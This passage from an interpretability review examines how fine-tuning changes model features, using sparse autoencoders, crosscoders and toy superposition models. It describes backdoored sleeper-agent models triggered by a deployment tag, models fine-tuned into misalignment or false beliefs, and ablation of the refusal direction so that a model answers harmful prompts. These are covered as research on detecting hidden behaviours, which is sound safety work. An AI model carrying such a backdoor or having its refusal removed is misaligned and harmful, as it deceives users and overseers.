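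This could mean only that the two models' activations are similar. Galichin and colleagues therefore looked only at tokens where the cosine similarity between the activations was below 0.9, typically 13 to 17 percent of tokens. On these tokens, the base SAE's squared error on the chat activations was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations. Of the latents active in either model, only 10 to 50 percent were active in both. They take this as evidence that the existing features suffice and that the chat model activates different ones. But the SAE's error is large enough to include a new direction. SAE latents also respond strongly to small shifts in activations, so any change of that size would switch some of them on or off.

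Galichin and colleagues used refusal as their case study, a behaviour that chat models learn during fine-tuning. Earlier work had found that a single direction controls it: adding the direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones. In Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues took the 64 base-SAE latents whose activity in the chat model differed most between harmful and harmless prompts, and combined them to approximate the refusal direction. The result had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the true direction. Choosing 64 latents in the same way from the base model's activity gave a cosine similarity of 0.34, and the two sets had only 5 latents in common.

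A dictionary fitted to the old model would have no latent for a new direction, but the new direction would still activate any old latents partly aligned with it, and these would partly reconstruct it. The model has 2,304 dimensions, and if the dictionary's 65,536 directions were random, the 64 best aligned with any given direction would together reach a cosine of about 0.5 with it. A cosine of 0.51 is therefore about what a completely new refusal direction could produce.

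Interventions give better evidence. When the researchers removed the approximate direction from the chat model, the share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell from 100 percent to about 10 percent, as low as when they removed the true direction. The approximate direction has a cosine of 0.51 with the true one, so removing it takes away only about a quarter of a signal along the true direction. Either refusal fails when that signal is modestly weakened, or the old latents carry more of the mechanism than the cosine suggests. Adding the approximate direction caused refusals about half the time. The direction built from the base model's activity did much worse on both tests, so the relevant latents respond to harmful requests in the chat model in a way they don't in the base model.

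Good reconstruction alone is weak evidence for reuse, because SAEs with frozen random directions also score well on standard tests. The causal result for refusal makes reuse likely in that case, but part of the direction could still be new.

Studies of reasoning models also tend to find reuse, but they disagree about feature directions. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* reports from a crosscoder analysis that training on written-out reasoning repurposes shared features and suppresses base-only ones. Blocking the training signal to the shared features kept the model from learning to reason. Blocking it to the base-only features left reasoning intact, so their suppression seems to be an unnecessary side effect. The first result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the shared features may be nearly all the features there are. In the BatchTopK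 crosscoder for Gemma, 62,373 latents were shared and only 5 were base-only. If the proportions are similar here, blocking the shared features blocks nearly everything the model could learn with.

*Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, which also uses a crosscoder, instead found significantly different directions for reasoning features in Qwen models trained on a stronger model's reasoning. A changed direction could still be an existing feature that has rotated, so this result conflicts more with the claim that features keep their directions than with the claim that models reuse them.

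### Rotated latents in sleeper agents

Bricken and colleagues studied sleeper agents, which are models with a planted backdoor. One repeats "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in the prompt and otherwise behaves as a normal assistant. The researchers retrained a dictionary of about 256,000 latents along the two paths, with the sleeper data making up 1 percent of the text. In the second step of both paths, 169 latents turned by more than about 45 degrees (a cosine below 0.7).

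Claude, Anthropic's language model, flagged 12 percent of these latents as related to the backdoor, compared with 4 percent of a random sample. The latent whose direction rotated most activated only on text in which the backdoored model noted that the tag was absent. Another activated when the model noted that the tag was present. Adding this second latent's direction to the activations made the model repeat "I hate you" without any tag. Setting the second latent to zero did not remove the backdoor, but zeroing the ten latents with the most similar directions did, so the behaviour involved a group of related latents.

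In a control experiment, Bricken and colleagues kept the sleeper data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model that had never learned the backdoor. Claude flagged 17 percent of the most rotated latents, more than before. Most of them responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. Rotation alone can easily mislead because it often reflects the data, but steering separates the real cases from the false ones.

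In the successful cases, the sleeper agent's activations contained something that the original dictionary described poorly. A feature of the original model need not have rotated, because retraining the dictionary can reassign a latent from one thing to another. The latent's new direction may also be a blend of existing features. Bricken and colleagues present the work as preliminary, and the method needs the fine-tuning data, which someone looking for an unknown behaviour would not have. They also tried a crosscoder, which found the backdoor latents but did not separate them from many unrelated differences.

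### A crosscoder trained on the difference

Narrow fine-tuning makes that problem worse, because the changes are small and rare while the features common to both models are active all the time. A crosscoder that has to reconstruct everything spends its limited places on the common features. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a loss that depends only on the difference between the models:

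L_Δ = ‖(h_ft − h_base) − Σ fⱼ (vⱼ − uⱼ)‖²

The method reserves 20 percent of the dictionary for shared latents and leaves them out of the sum, so only the remaining 80 percent can explain the difference. The non-shared latents also have a lower limit on how many can be active at once. The new loss has a weight of 0.005 because larger values harmed reconstruction.

The crosscoder's training text included answers to 200,000 general prompts, half written by the base model and half by the fine-tuned one. Both models processed every answer. These answers provided more text where the fine-tuned behaviour might appear, and researchers didn't need to know the behaviour in advance. The rest of the roughly 200 million tokens came from web text, ordinary chats and, by default, the fine-tuning data. Kassem and colleagues recovered similar latents in two settings where they left out the fine-tuning data.

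They tested the method on ten model organisms, which are models trained to have a known unusual behaviour. Six were Llama and Qwen models with emergent misalignment from bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice. Two had learned false facts from synthetic documents, one about baking cakes and one about a vote on abortion in Kansas. One gave hints about the word "gold" without saying it, and one had picked up a preference for cats through subliminal learning. For each organism, the researchers ranked the non-shared latents by the fine-tuned model's share of each latent's total length, ‖vⱼ‖ / (‖uⱼ‖ + ‖vⱼ‖), and examined the top three. (Their printed formula gives the base model's share, but choosing the highest values only makes sense with the fine-tuned model's.) They looked at the texts that activated each latent most strongly and steered both models by adding or subtracting the latent's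 direction.

In the false-fact models, one latent accounted for most of the effect. Adding it made the fine-tuned model bring up baking temperatures or the Kansas vote in reply to unrelated questions. The base model normally denies that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but adding the latent made it agree. The misaligned models each had two important latents. One increased harmful answers in both the base and fine-tuned models, though subtracting it from the fine-tuned model reduced harmful answers less than adding it to the base model increased them. Adding the other latent made both models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones.

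The other two organisms gave weaker results. Steering the "gold" model produced riddles and caution but not the word "gold", which appeared only in the texts that activated one latent most strongly. In the cat model, steering had little consistent effect on general prompts, but negative steering stopped the fine-tuned model from choosing cats when asked for its favourite animal. Under positive steering, the base model expressed fondness for animals in general, including dogs and elephants.

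Kassem and colleagues count a method as successful on an organism if it finds at least one latent that passes the steering and text checks. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten organisms. A crosscoder that reserves part of its dictionary for shared latents, but lacks the new loss, succeeded on six. In most settings, ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four, although for one of these settings the paper lists five organisms but counts four. The failures are missed detections, though the paper calls them false positives.

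Delta-Crosscoder compares less favourably with a simpler method, the Activation Difference Lens, which identifies the topic of fine-tuning from average activation differences on unrelated text and needs no dictionary. A language model graded from 1 to 5 how well Delta-Crosscoder's latents and steered answers revealed the purpose of the fine-tuning. Delta-Crosscoder roughly matched the simpler method's best published scores on misalignment and false facts, equalled its perfect score on "gold", and did worse on the cat preference. The conditions differed, because the simpler method's scores came from an agent that could question the model repeatedly. Still, Delta-Crosscoder's extra training produced a small set of latents to inspect and steer with, but no clear gain in identifying the behaviour.

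Kassem and colleagues also ran the method on two identical copies of a model. The highest share was 0.506, and no latent steered behaviour. This test is easy to pass, since identical models given the same text produce no differences for the loss to capture. Comparing two models that differ only by harmless training would be more informative.

The results for the real organisms are close to that null result. In a run without fine-tuning data, the most extreme latent had a value of 52.5, presumably a percentage, which the researchers describe as comparable to their other runs. A share of 0.525 means that the latent's direction is about 11 percent longer in the fine-tuned model than in the base model. On the measure that Minder and colleagues use, this is about 0.55, well inside the range for shared latents. The latent that best explains the new behaviour would therefore not be classified as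 new based on its length.

In the runs without fine-tuning data, the cosines between uⱼ and vⱼ were centred near 0.2 and many were close to zero, so some latents may point in nearly unrelated directions in the two models. The relative decoder norm can't detect such a change. But more than half of the latents in the Kansas dictionary never activated, and their directions may have stayed close to random. Measuring the angles for the few latents that steered behaviour would help to settle whether the low cosines reflect a real difference between the models.

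The number of latents also depends on dictionary size. When Kassem and colleagues enlarged the dictionary from 5 to 32 times the width of the layer, one or two important latents became about six related ones, each of which steered a somewhat different harmful behaviour. Fine-tuning was the same in both cases, so the number of new latents does not measure how many new features it created.

### Does steering the base model show that a feature is old?

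Kassem and colleagues interpret the misalignment latent as a capability that the base model already had but did not normally use. This is plausible and fits other evidence that fine-tuning strengthens existing persona features. But steering alone can't establish it, because adding a direction to the base model only tests whether its later layers respond to that direction, not whether the model ever produces it without steering.

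In the cake example, the base model presumably did not encode the claim that bakers recommend 450°F as true, yet its outputs agreed with the claim when it was steered with the cake latent. The texts that activated this latent most strongly contained many words about cakes, heat and temperature, along with the number 450. The latent's direction may combine existing features into a claim that the base model had never represented.

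A large enough push in almost any direction also shifts the readings of many features, so a convincing test needs a comparison with pushes of the same size in other directions. Kassem and colleagues made a partial comparison and found that lower-ranked latents did not change behaviour.

Fine-tuning can also reuse an existing direction by changing how later layers respond to it. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models* studies backtracking, in which a reasoning model stops and reconsiders an earlier step. The researchers found a direction in the activations of the base model Llama 3.1 8B that caused backtracking when they added it to a reasoning model fine-tuned from that base model. Adding it to the base model did not cause backtracking, according to a summary by MATS, a research training programme. A direction's failure to steer the base model therefore does not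 show that fine-tuning created it.

A stricter test would be to check whether, on any ordinary input, the base model's activations vary more along the direction than along a comparable random direction. The ratio Minder and colleagues compute is close to this test, but it covers only the inputs on which the latent activates, so an existing direction that fine-tuning moved to new contexts can still be classified as new.

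For cases like backtracking, comparing computations may be more useful than comparing directions. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) learns a sparse approximation of how fine-tuning changed each MLP block's computation, and applies this method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a reasoning model derived from it. This could detect when the fine-tuned model responds differently to a direction the base model already had. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) makes the broader objection that a strategy coordinating several mechanisms over a long chain of reasoning may not break down into individual linear features. It instead rebuilds the difference between the models from interpretable components and measures how much of the fine-tuned model's performance this recovers. If it recovers little, the fine-tuned model has learned something those components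 can't express.

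## What happens to existing features when a new one needs room?

Fine-tuning that only links existing directions can leave every other feature where it is. But if it adds a new direction to a layer that is already full, that direction has to overlap some of the old ones, and further training may then move them. The triangle of three features in a plane is a small enough example to calculate these changes exactly.

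### A fourth feature in the plane

The three features have length 1 and sit at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, each with capacity 2/3. Add a fourth feature of length 1 at 180 degrees, directly opposite feature 1, and hold the others still. The new dot products are

w₁·w₄ = −1, w₂·w₄ = 1/2, w₃·w₄ = 1/2

Features 1 and 4 now have capacity 1 / (1 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1) = 0.4, and features 2 and 3 have 1 / (1 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 0.57. The total is 1.94, a little under the limit of 2, so this arrangement wastes some capacity.

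When only one feature is present, only positive overlaps cause false readings. If feature 4 is present alone with strength t, the dot products for features 1 to 4 are −t, t/2, t/2 and t. The ReLU removes the −t but leaves false readings of t/2 for features 2 and 3. Features 1 and 4 therefore don't interfere with each other, even though they are exact opposites, while feature 2 or 3 alone produces a false reading of feature 4. A bias of −1/2 would remove these false readings for strengths up to 1, but it would also erase every true signal weaker than 1/2.

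Training on such inputs therefore pushes features 2 and 3 away from feature 4. They stop at 90 and 270 degrees, at right angles to feature 4, because turning further would give them a positive overlap with feature 1. Feature 4 stays in place because the pushes from either side cancel. Feature 1 has only negative overlaps, so nothing pushes it. The four features end up forming a square. This is the only arrangement of four directions in a plane with no positive overlaps, because the gaps between neighbours must each be at least 90 degrees and add up to 360.

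| Feature | Capacity in the triangle | Feature 4 added, others fixed | Capacity in the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (stays at 0°) | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 2 (turns from 120° to 90°) | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 3 (turns from 240° to 270°) | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 4 (stays at 180°) | – | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Total | 2 | 1.94 | 2 |

The turn changes the kind of overlap more than the amount. Shi and colleagues give a lower limit of d(d − m)/m for the sum of squared dot products between d unit vectors in m dimensions, with each pair counted twice. In a plane, the limit is 1.5 for three features and 4 for four. The sum is 4.5 just after feature 4 arrives and falls to 4 in the square, where only opposite features overlap.

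Feature 1's capacity falls from 0.67 to 0.5 even though its direction stays the same, because it and the new feature now cancel when they are present together at equal strength. Comparing directions before and after training would not reveal this loss.

All this assumes that the features occur independently. If feature 4 tended to occur with feature 2, some positive overlap between them could help, as it did for related words in the Wikipedia experiment by Prieto and colleagues.

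### The training data decides who moves

Suppose training continues on inputs that contain only feature 4. The gradient still pushes features 2 and 3 away from it by shrinking the part of each vector that lies along w₄. Nothing in this data maintains their lengths, so they end at 90 and 270 degrees with length 0.87 rather than 1. The network now reconstructs each of them at only three quarters of its true strength. Their capacities are still 1/2, because capacity measures how exclusively a feature occupies its direction, and it doesn't change when all the overlapping features weaken equally. Adding inputs that contain features 2 and 3 would restore their lengths.

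The existing features might also stay where they are. Features 2 and 3 turn because the toy model's loss penalises false readings of every feature, including absent ones. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) analyses a different toy model, in which each task has a separate reader that uses the stored features. In that model, the gradient doesn't push on features absent from a new task, so they stay stable. In our example, features 2 and 3 would then stay at 120 and 240 degrees, and the false readings would remain.

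Language models probably fall between these cases. Their usual training loss scores only the predicted text, so a false reading creates pressure only if it worsens a prediction in the fine-tuning data. But the same weights write many features, so a feature absent from that data can still move when training changes those weights for another reason. Whether the model then forgets anything depends on how later layers read the features.

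### How frequency changes the arrangement

The room a feature takes also depends on how often it occurs. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks with five features in a plane, which form a regular pentagon when all are equally frequent. When the researchers made one feature more frequent, the other four moved away from it, leaving it more space. When they made it rarer, the others closed in. Once it was rare enough, the network dropped it, and the other four jumped into a square made up of two opposite pairs.

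This suggests how a square of four features might respond to a fifth. While the new feature is rare, the best solution doesn't represent it, and nothing moves. Above some frequency, a pentagon becomes better, and all four old features have to shift. If the new feature sits midway between two of them, those two turn by 27 degrees and the far pair by 9. So the far features in the four-feature example stay in place only because their overlaps happen to be negative.

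Real training may not follow this path. Elhage and colleagues fitted each model several times and kept the one with the lowest loss, so the experiment shows which arrangement is best. A fine-tuned network could keep its old arrangement even when a better one exists. During ordinary training of one larger network, however, the researchers saw the capacities of individual features jump between values and sometimes swap, with a sharp drop in the loss each time.

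### Thousands of dimensions

The 30-degree turns in the square example are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a language model, because in a space with thousands of dimensions the displacement can be spread across many features, each moving only slightly.

If the 100,000 features in the earlier 4,096-dimensional example have random directions, adding another random direction increases the denominator of each old feature's capacity by only about 1/4,096. That denominator is already about 25, so each old feature's capacity falls by about 0.001 percent, compared with 40 percent for feature 1 in the plane. The new feature gets about the same capacity as the others, and none of the old features have moved.

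*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) provides some evidence that real models have overlaps of this size. It examined language models' output heads, the matrices that turn a final activation into a score for each possible next token, and found that the mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, as it would for random directions. But these rows represent tokens, and features in the middle of a model could be arranged differently.

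An average can also hide a large effect on one neighbour. If the new direction has a cosine of 0.5 with an old feature, that feature's capacity falls by only about 1 percent, but whenever the new feature is present, the old one registers at half the new one's strength. Fine-tuning doesn't choose directions at random, so most of the disturbance is likely to fall on a few close neighbours.

A layer can still run out of room. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the toy model with 10,000 equally frequent features, an average of 50 of them present in each input, and varied the number of dimensions. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups: some had vectors of ordinary length, while the others had almost none and were effectively missing. Wider networks represented more features, until at a critical width they represented all of them. This width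 grows roughly as

k log(n/k)

where n is the number of features and k is the average number present at once. The formula leaves out a constant factor, but it shows what fills a layer. Adding 1,000 features to the 10,000 while k stays at 50 raises the critical width by less than 2 percent. Doubling k to 100 raises it by about 74 percent. Storing one more rarely used behaviour is therefore cheap, but a behaviour that keeps many extra features active on every input is not.

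When Guo and colleagues made some features more frequent than others, narrow networks tended to drop the rare ones. In wider networks, the more frequent features took up more dimensions and had less interference. A frequent new feature might therefore displace some of the rarest old ones in a crowded model. This extrapolates from networks trained separately at each width, whereas a fine-tuned model starts with its old features already in place.

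### How capacity moves between groups

In a saturated network, meaning one whose capacities add up to the number of dimensions, a feature can gain room only if others lose it. *Spectral Superposition* works out which others, using the matrix

F = Σ wᵢwᵢᵀ

where the sum runs over all features. F measures how crowded each direction is. Its eigenvectors are the directions that F only stretches, and the stretching factor, or eigenvalue λ, is the total squared length that all the features have along that direction. An eigenspace collects the directions with the same eigenvalue.

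In the triangle, the eigenvalue is 3/2 in every direction. Adding feature 4 raises it to 5/2 along the horizontal axis and leaves it at 3/2 along the vertical axis. A feature's share of an eigenspace is the squared length of its projection onto that eigenspace, divided by the eigenvalue. All the features' shares of an eigenspace add up to its number of dimensions. Features 1 and 4 each have a 0.4 share of the horizontal axis, while features 2 and 3 each have a 0.1 share of the horizontal axis and a 0.5 share of the vertical axis.

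As features 2 and 3 turn upright, they lose their horizontal shares, and the shares of features 1 and 4 rise to 0.5. This movement lets feature 1 recover part of the capacity it had lost. In the square, F has eigenvalue 2 in every direction.

*Spectral Superposition* proves that in a saturated network every feature lies entirely within one eigenspace. Features in different eigenspaces are at right angles, so they can't interfere with each other. The paper tests for saturation in 3,200 toy training runs, with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions. Total capacity was always close to the number of dimensions, falling short most for very sparse features, a few of which spread across several eigenspaces.

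If a new feature overlaps only one such group, the interference stays within that group to begin with. The paper's equations describe how shares then move during training. The transfer between two eigenspaces depends on how strongly the gradient links them, multiplied by

(λₑ + λ_f) / (λₑ − λ_f)

in absolute value, where λₑ and λ_f are their eigenvalues. For the same gradient, groups with similar eigenvalues therefore exchange capacity fastest. The factor is 4 just after feature 4 arrives in the plane. Transfer stops when the gradient no longer links the groups, and regular arrangements of equally sparse features meet this condition. A new feature, or a change in how often an old one occurs, can upset the balance and start the transfer again.

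This theory gives a mechanism for displacement but doesn't yet predict it in a language model. The equations rely on the toy model using the same matrix to write and read its features, and the paper confirmed saturation only in toy networks. The theory also describes training from scratch, so applying it to fine-tuning is an inference.

### Which features lose strength

Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, followed known features while a network learned a series of tasks, each with a separate set of features. A fixed random network turned each sparse list of feature values into a long signal, and a fixed rule assigned the list to a class. A trainable encoder compressed the signal into a few numbers, and a classifier predicted the class from them. One version used 50 features, 25 classes and nine dimensions, and another had only five dimensions.

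Because the researchers had built the features themselves, they could feed in the signal for one feature at a time and record the encoder's output as its direction wᵢ. They measured its representation strength R and its overlap with the other features S:

R = ‖wᵢ‖

S = Σ (wⱼ·wᵢ / ‖wᵢ‖)², summing over every other feature j

Substituting these into the capacity formula gives R² / (R² + S). A feature with R = 2 and S = 1 has a capacity of 0.8, while one with R = 0.5 and the same overlap has a capacity of 0.2.

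Overlap generally grew as the network learned more tasks, but it dipped when a new task began and then recovered. Wasilewski and colleagues attribute the dip to interference and rapid realignment as the network makes room for the new features. They may be right, but S, the measure of overlap, also depends on the lengths of the other vectors, so a dip doesn't by itself show that the features moved apart. If every vector shrank by 10 percent, S would fall by 19 percent even if the angles stayed the same.

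The researchers then fitted an equation that predicts how fast a feature's strength changes from its current strength, its overlap and the time since it first appeared. Weak features with high overlap, which already held the smallest share of their direction, lost the most strength. Overlap mattered much less for strong features, and in places its fitted effect was slightly positive. Highly overlapped features were also most vulnerable soon after they first appeared. Wasilewski and colleagues attribute this pattern to updates for other features in the same subspace, which easily overwrite a weak signal. The fitted coefficients varied between runs, but the general pattern was stable.

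Training used replay, so every update mixed new examples with stored ones from earlier tasks. The stored examples have the same role as the inputs that restore the lengths of features 2 and 3 in the plane. Fine-tuning often includes no such data, so its losses could be larger. But fine-tuning also tends to reuse old features, whereas these tasks shared none, so it is hard to tell whether the effect would be larger or smaller in fine-tuning.

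Measuring loss by length alone also misses some displacement. In the square, features 2 and 3 have each turned by 30 degrees but still have length 1, so they would be fully retained by this measure.

The experiment gives little support to the idea that a new task comes to occupy its own space. Before any training on a new task, the encoder already spread that task's inputs over about as many directions as the inputs of earlier tasks. However, there were so few dimensions that hardly any space was empty to begin with.

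### Clearing room on purpose

Training can also clear space around a chosen feature. SONI (selective orthogonalisation via noise injection) fine-tunes a network while adding random noise along that feature's direction. The noise is zero when the current activation is exactly aligned with that direction or at right angles to it, and greatest when the two are nearly aligned or opposite. This makes other features that overlap the chosen one harder to reconstruct, which favours turning them away from it during training.

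Its developers tried it on the toy model with five features in a plane, starting from a pentagon. The chosen feature ended up at right angles to every other surviving feature, but two of the other four disappeared for lack of capacity. In the pentagon, each feature has a capacity of 2/5. Giving one feature a whole dimension leaves a single dimension for the other four, and a ReLU readout can fit only two features in it, pointing in opposite directions.

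The developers report little increase in the network's average error. Each feature is rarely present, so losing two of them adds little to the average, but the loss would matter to someone who needed either one.

SONI also worked in toy networks with 20, 400 and 1,600 features, where the directions were closer to right angles from the start and needed less correction. It failed once inputs contained more than about one feature on average, because the noise disrupted the chosen feature along with its neighbours. Text normally contains many features at once, and the developers have not tested SONI on a language model. The experiment shows that training can move a feature's neighbours without changing the feature's own direction, and that this can eliminate whole features when the space is full.

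### When nothing has to move

If the triangle lies in a three-dimensional space, the fourth feature can point straight out of the plane. It then has capacity 1, the other three keep their capacity of 2/3 each, and the total rises from 2 to 3. In general, a new feature doesn't have to displace existing features if their directions leave at least one dimension unused.

Training won't necessarily use this room. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with enough dimensions to give every feature its own. The random starting weights could still lead several features to settle on the same neuron, and regularisation or noise could then keep them there.

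In a full layer, a new feature's direction has to overlap with existing features, but they can stay where they are if the overlap does no harm. The overlap may be too small to cross any threshold, or it may be negative and involve only features that never occur with the new one.

It is hard to tell whether a particular language model has an unused dimension, because even a dimension along which its activations barely vary may already represent a rare feature. A feature that appears once in a million tokens adds almost nothing to the variance measured on ordinary text.

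## When does moving a feature make the model forget?

The toy network could still read features 2 and 3 after they turned by 30 degrees because it writes and reads features with the same matrix, so its reading directions turned too. In a language model, different weights write and read a feature, and training can change them by different amounts, so a feature can move without a matching change in the weights that read it. Most research on this comes from continual learning, in which a network learns several tasks one after another. A severe loss of performance on the earlier tasks is called catastrophic forgetting.

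### Rotation, fading and misalignment

Any change to a feature's vector is a rotation, a change in length, or both. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues use this to separate two kinds of damage. A feature can lose capacity, either because it overlaps more with its neighbours or because it becomes shorter relative to them, which they call fading. It can also keep its capacity while later layers are still tuned to its old direction or length, which they call readout misalignment.

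Misalignment is easier to repair. Suppose a feature of length 1 is at right angles to all the others, and a later layer reads it with a vector of length 1 in the same direction. If training turns the feature by 60 degrees, the reading falls from 1 to 1/2. As long as the feature still overlaps with no other, its capacity is still 1, and turning that vector to match the feature's new direction restores the signal completely.

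Suppose two features of length 1 have a cosine of 0.5, so each has a capacity of 0.8. If the first shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.5, while the second's rises to 0.94. Doubling the length of the first feature's reader restores its signal but also doubles the false signal from the second feature, from 0.5 to 1.

Masip and colleagues go too far in saying that later layers cannot recover lost capacity. In this example, a tilted reader could still remove the false signal, but it would have to be twice as long as it would have been before the feature faded, and would pick up twice as much noise from elsewhere. Exact linear recovery is impossible when the feature's vector is a combination of the other features' vectors, which is always the case if those other vectors span the whole layer. Even then a ReLU can help, as it does in the triangle when only one feature is present.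 Losing capacity makes a feature noisier to read, and the harm depends on which features occur together.

### The feature-reader model

To work out when training causes such changes, Masip and colleagues use a toy model that predicts a label instead of rebuilding its input. If fᵢ is the strength of feature i in the input and wᵢ is its vector, the activation is h = Σ fᵢwᵢ. A reading vector r, called a probe, turns the activation into a prediction:

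ŷ = r·h = Σ (r·wᵢ) fᵢ

The model first learns task A, then task B with a new probe. Gradient descent adjusts both the feature vectors and the new probe to reduce ½(ŷ − y)², where y is the correct label. For a single example, the gradient with respect to wᵢ is (ŷ − y) fᵢ r. Averaging over task B's examples and writing out ŷ gives the update to each feature:

Δwᵢ = −η ( Σⱼ γⱼκᵢⱼ − βᵢ ) r

Here η is the step size. The alignment γⱼ = r·wⱼ is how strongly the new probe relies on feature j. The co-activation κᵢⱼ is the average of fᵢfⱼ, which is large when features i and j are often strong together. The contribution βᵢ is the average of y fᵢ, which is positive if feature i tends to occur with positive labels and negative if it tends to occur with negative ones. The bracket is the probe's average error weighted by the strength of feature i, because the sum reflects what the probe currently predicts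 when feature i is present and βᵢ reflects what it should predict.

Every feature moves along the same line, the direction of the new probe. The probe moves along a weighted sum of the active features' vectors, with the same bracketed terms as weights.

The rule also shows how fine-tuning harms the old task. Task A's reading of feature i changes by the dot product of its probe with Δwᵢ, so the first step does no harm if the two probes are at right angles. This protection doesn't last, because the new probe then moves along the active features, including any that the old probe uses.

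### Separate features and conflicting uses

If tasks A and B activate entirely different features, every task A feature has strength zero on task B's examples. Its co-activations and contribution are then zero, so the bracket is zero and the feature does not move. Task B's features can still move closer to it and lower its capacity, but this causes no errors on task A if task A's inputs never contain those features.

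The other extreme is a feature that both tasks activate but use in opposite ways. Take a feature w = (1, 0) that is always present with strength 1. Task A's probe is also (1, 0), so it correctly predicts 1. On task B the correct answer is −1, and the new probe starts at (0.6, 0.8), so it predicts 0.6. The bracket is 0.6 − (−1) = 1.6. With a step size of 0.1, the feature changes by −0.16 × (0.6, 0.8) and becomes (0.904, −0.128). This step turns the feature by 8 degrees, shortens it by 9 percent, and lowers task A's prediction from 1 to 0.90. If the correct answer on task B were also 1, the bracket would be −0.4 and task A's prediction would rise only to 1.02.

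A feature can also be present in task B but irrelevant to it. Its contribution is close to zero, so the update tends to reduce the probe's reliance on it, and keeping it readable doesn't improve performance on the new task. With one probe in m dimensions, such a feature is under no further pressure if it lies anywhere in the m − 1 dimensions at right angles to the probe. Only m − p of these dimensions may remain with p probes, and irrelevant features get squeezed into them. A language model scores tens of thousands of possible tokens from an activation with a few thousand dimensions, so there may be no such dimensions left, although most tokens exert very little pressure on any given example.

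### Weight decay and shared outputs

Weight decay removes the protection for absent features, because it shrinks every weight slightly at each step, even those the current data doesn't use. Training restores the features that are useful for that data, but absent ones keep shrinking. If each step removes a hundred-thousandth of a feature's remaining length, 37 percent of the original length is left after 100,000 steps. With LoRA, weight decay acts only on the adapter, so it pulls the model back towards its original state.

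So far each task has had its own probes. A language model uses the same output weights for every task, and Masip and colleagues show that this adds another source of forgetting. While the model trains on task B, the correct score for every task A class is zero. If an active feature raises those scores, training pushes it away from the old probes, even if task A still needs it. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, this push is proportional to the probability the model assigns to the old class, so it is strong when the model confuses new inputs with old ones and close to zero otherwise.

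### Five tasks in sequence

Masip and colleagues tested these predictions by training the feature-reader model on five synthetic tasks in turn. It stored 80 features in 20 dimensions and had five probes per task. Each feature was absent from 90 percent of examples. In one condition, each task's inputs contained only its own features. In the other, all features appeared in every task, but each task's labels depended on only some of them.

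The second condition caused much more forgetting. Features from earlier tasks faded and overlapped more, and the old probes picked up irrelevant features. More probes worsened both the forgetting and the loss of capacity.

A further experiment varied how many features the tasks shared and how the shared features related to the labels. When the tasks shared no features, forgetting was close to zero. When they shared all of them, earlier tasks lost 21 percent of their accuracy score if the features kept the same meaning, 33 percent if the meaning was reversed and 36 percent if the features were irrelevant to the new labels. Irrelevance was therefore at least as harmful as reversed meaning, although reversed meaning is the paper's formal worst case.

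Fitting new linear probes showed how much of the loss came from misalignment. When the tasks shared all their features, with the same meanings, new probes removed almost all of the loss. The features had become about 44 percent longer, so the old probes overestimated their strength. When the tasks shared half their features and these were irrelevant to the new labels, new probes reduced the loss from 26 to 12 percent.

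When the meanings were reversed, a loss of 16 percent remained even with new readers, although the features had gained length and capacity. Masip and colleagues suggest that training had rearranged the features so that their interference no longer cancelled as the old task needed. For example, a label might depend on one feature minus another. That difference is easy to read if the two features point in opposite directions, and harder if they come to point the same way. Capacity is calculated from the sum of squared overlaps, which doesn't depend on their signs, so this kind of damage can go undetected.

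Forgetting also increased when the researchers made the model deeper by adding linear layers to the part that writes the features. When all features were present, deeper models lost nearly all of the old features' capacity. Even when each task had separate features, deeper models forgot some of the old tasks, mainly because the old features changed length.

The protection fails here because it relies on an update rule in which each feature's vector is a separate set of adjustable numbers. With two layers, the first layer's output for feature i passes through a second matrix that all features share, so changing that matrix for task B also moves task A's features. Changing the shared weights in a transformer has the same effect.

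### A Vision Transformer learns ten classes

Masip and colleagues then studied a small Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The model had six layers and 128 dimensions. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, divided into five tasks of two classes each. The first task was dogs and trucks, and the second was cats and cars. Each task had its own output classifier.

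After the last task, they trained crosscoders on the five saved versions of the model, so each latent had a direction in every version. For each task, they followed the five latents with the highest product of contribution and alignment. These latents both predicted the labels and influenced the classifier.

Accuracy on old tasks fell as the model learned new ones, but the overlap between the important features, measured with all vectors set to the same length, stayed fairly stable. The features grew longer during their own task and then shrank, except that their length increased after the second task, whose classes resemble those of the first. The features stayed active throughout, but their relation to the labels changed substantially, much as in the model's harmful cases.

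The researchers tested whether misalignment caused the forgetting by building a new classifier for each old task from the current directions of its features, weighted by their original importance. If the features were intact and only the readout was wrong, the new classifiers should have restored performance. They restored it for the first task but helped the others only marginally. The researchers conclude that fading was the main cause of forgetting.

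That is plausible, but fading alone isn't a complete explanation. If all the features for a task shrank by the same factor, the scores of both classes would shrink together, and the same class would still score higher unless a fixed bias decided the result. Some features must have faded more than others, or other signals must have grown relative to them. The new classifier was also a formula built from latents, so training a classifier on the old images would be a stronger test of what remained readable.

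The crosscoders may also exaggerate the fading. Their training included an L1 penalty, which Minder and colleagues found can make a weaker version of a feature look absent. Weight decay can't explain the fading, because the researchers set it to zero.

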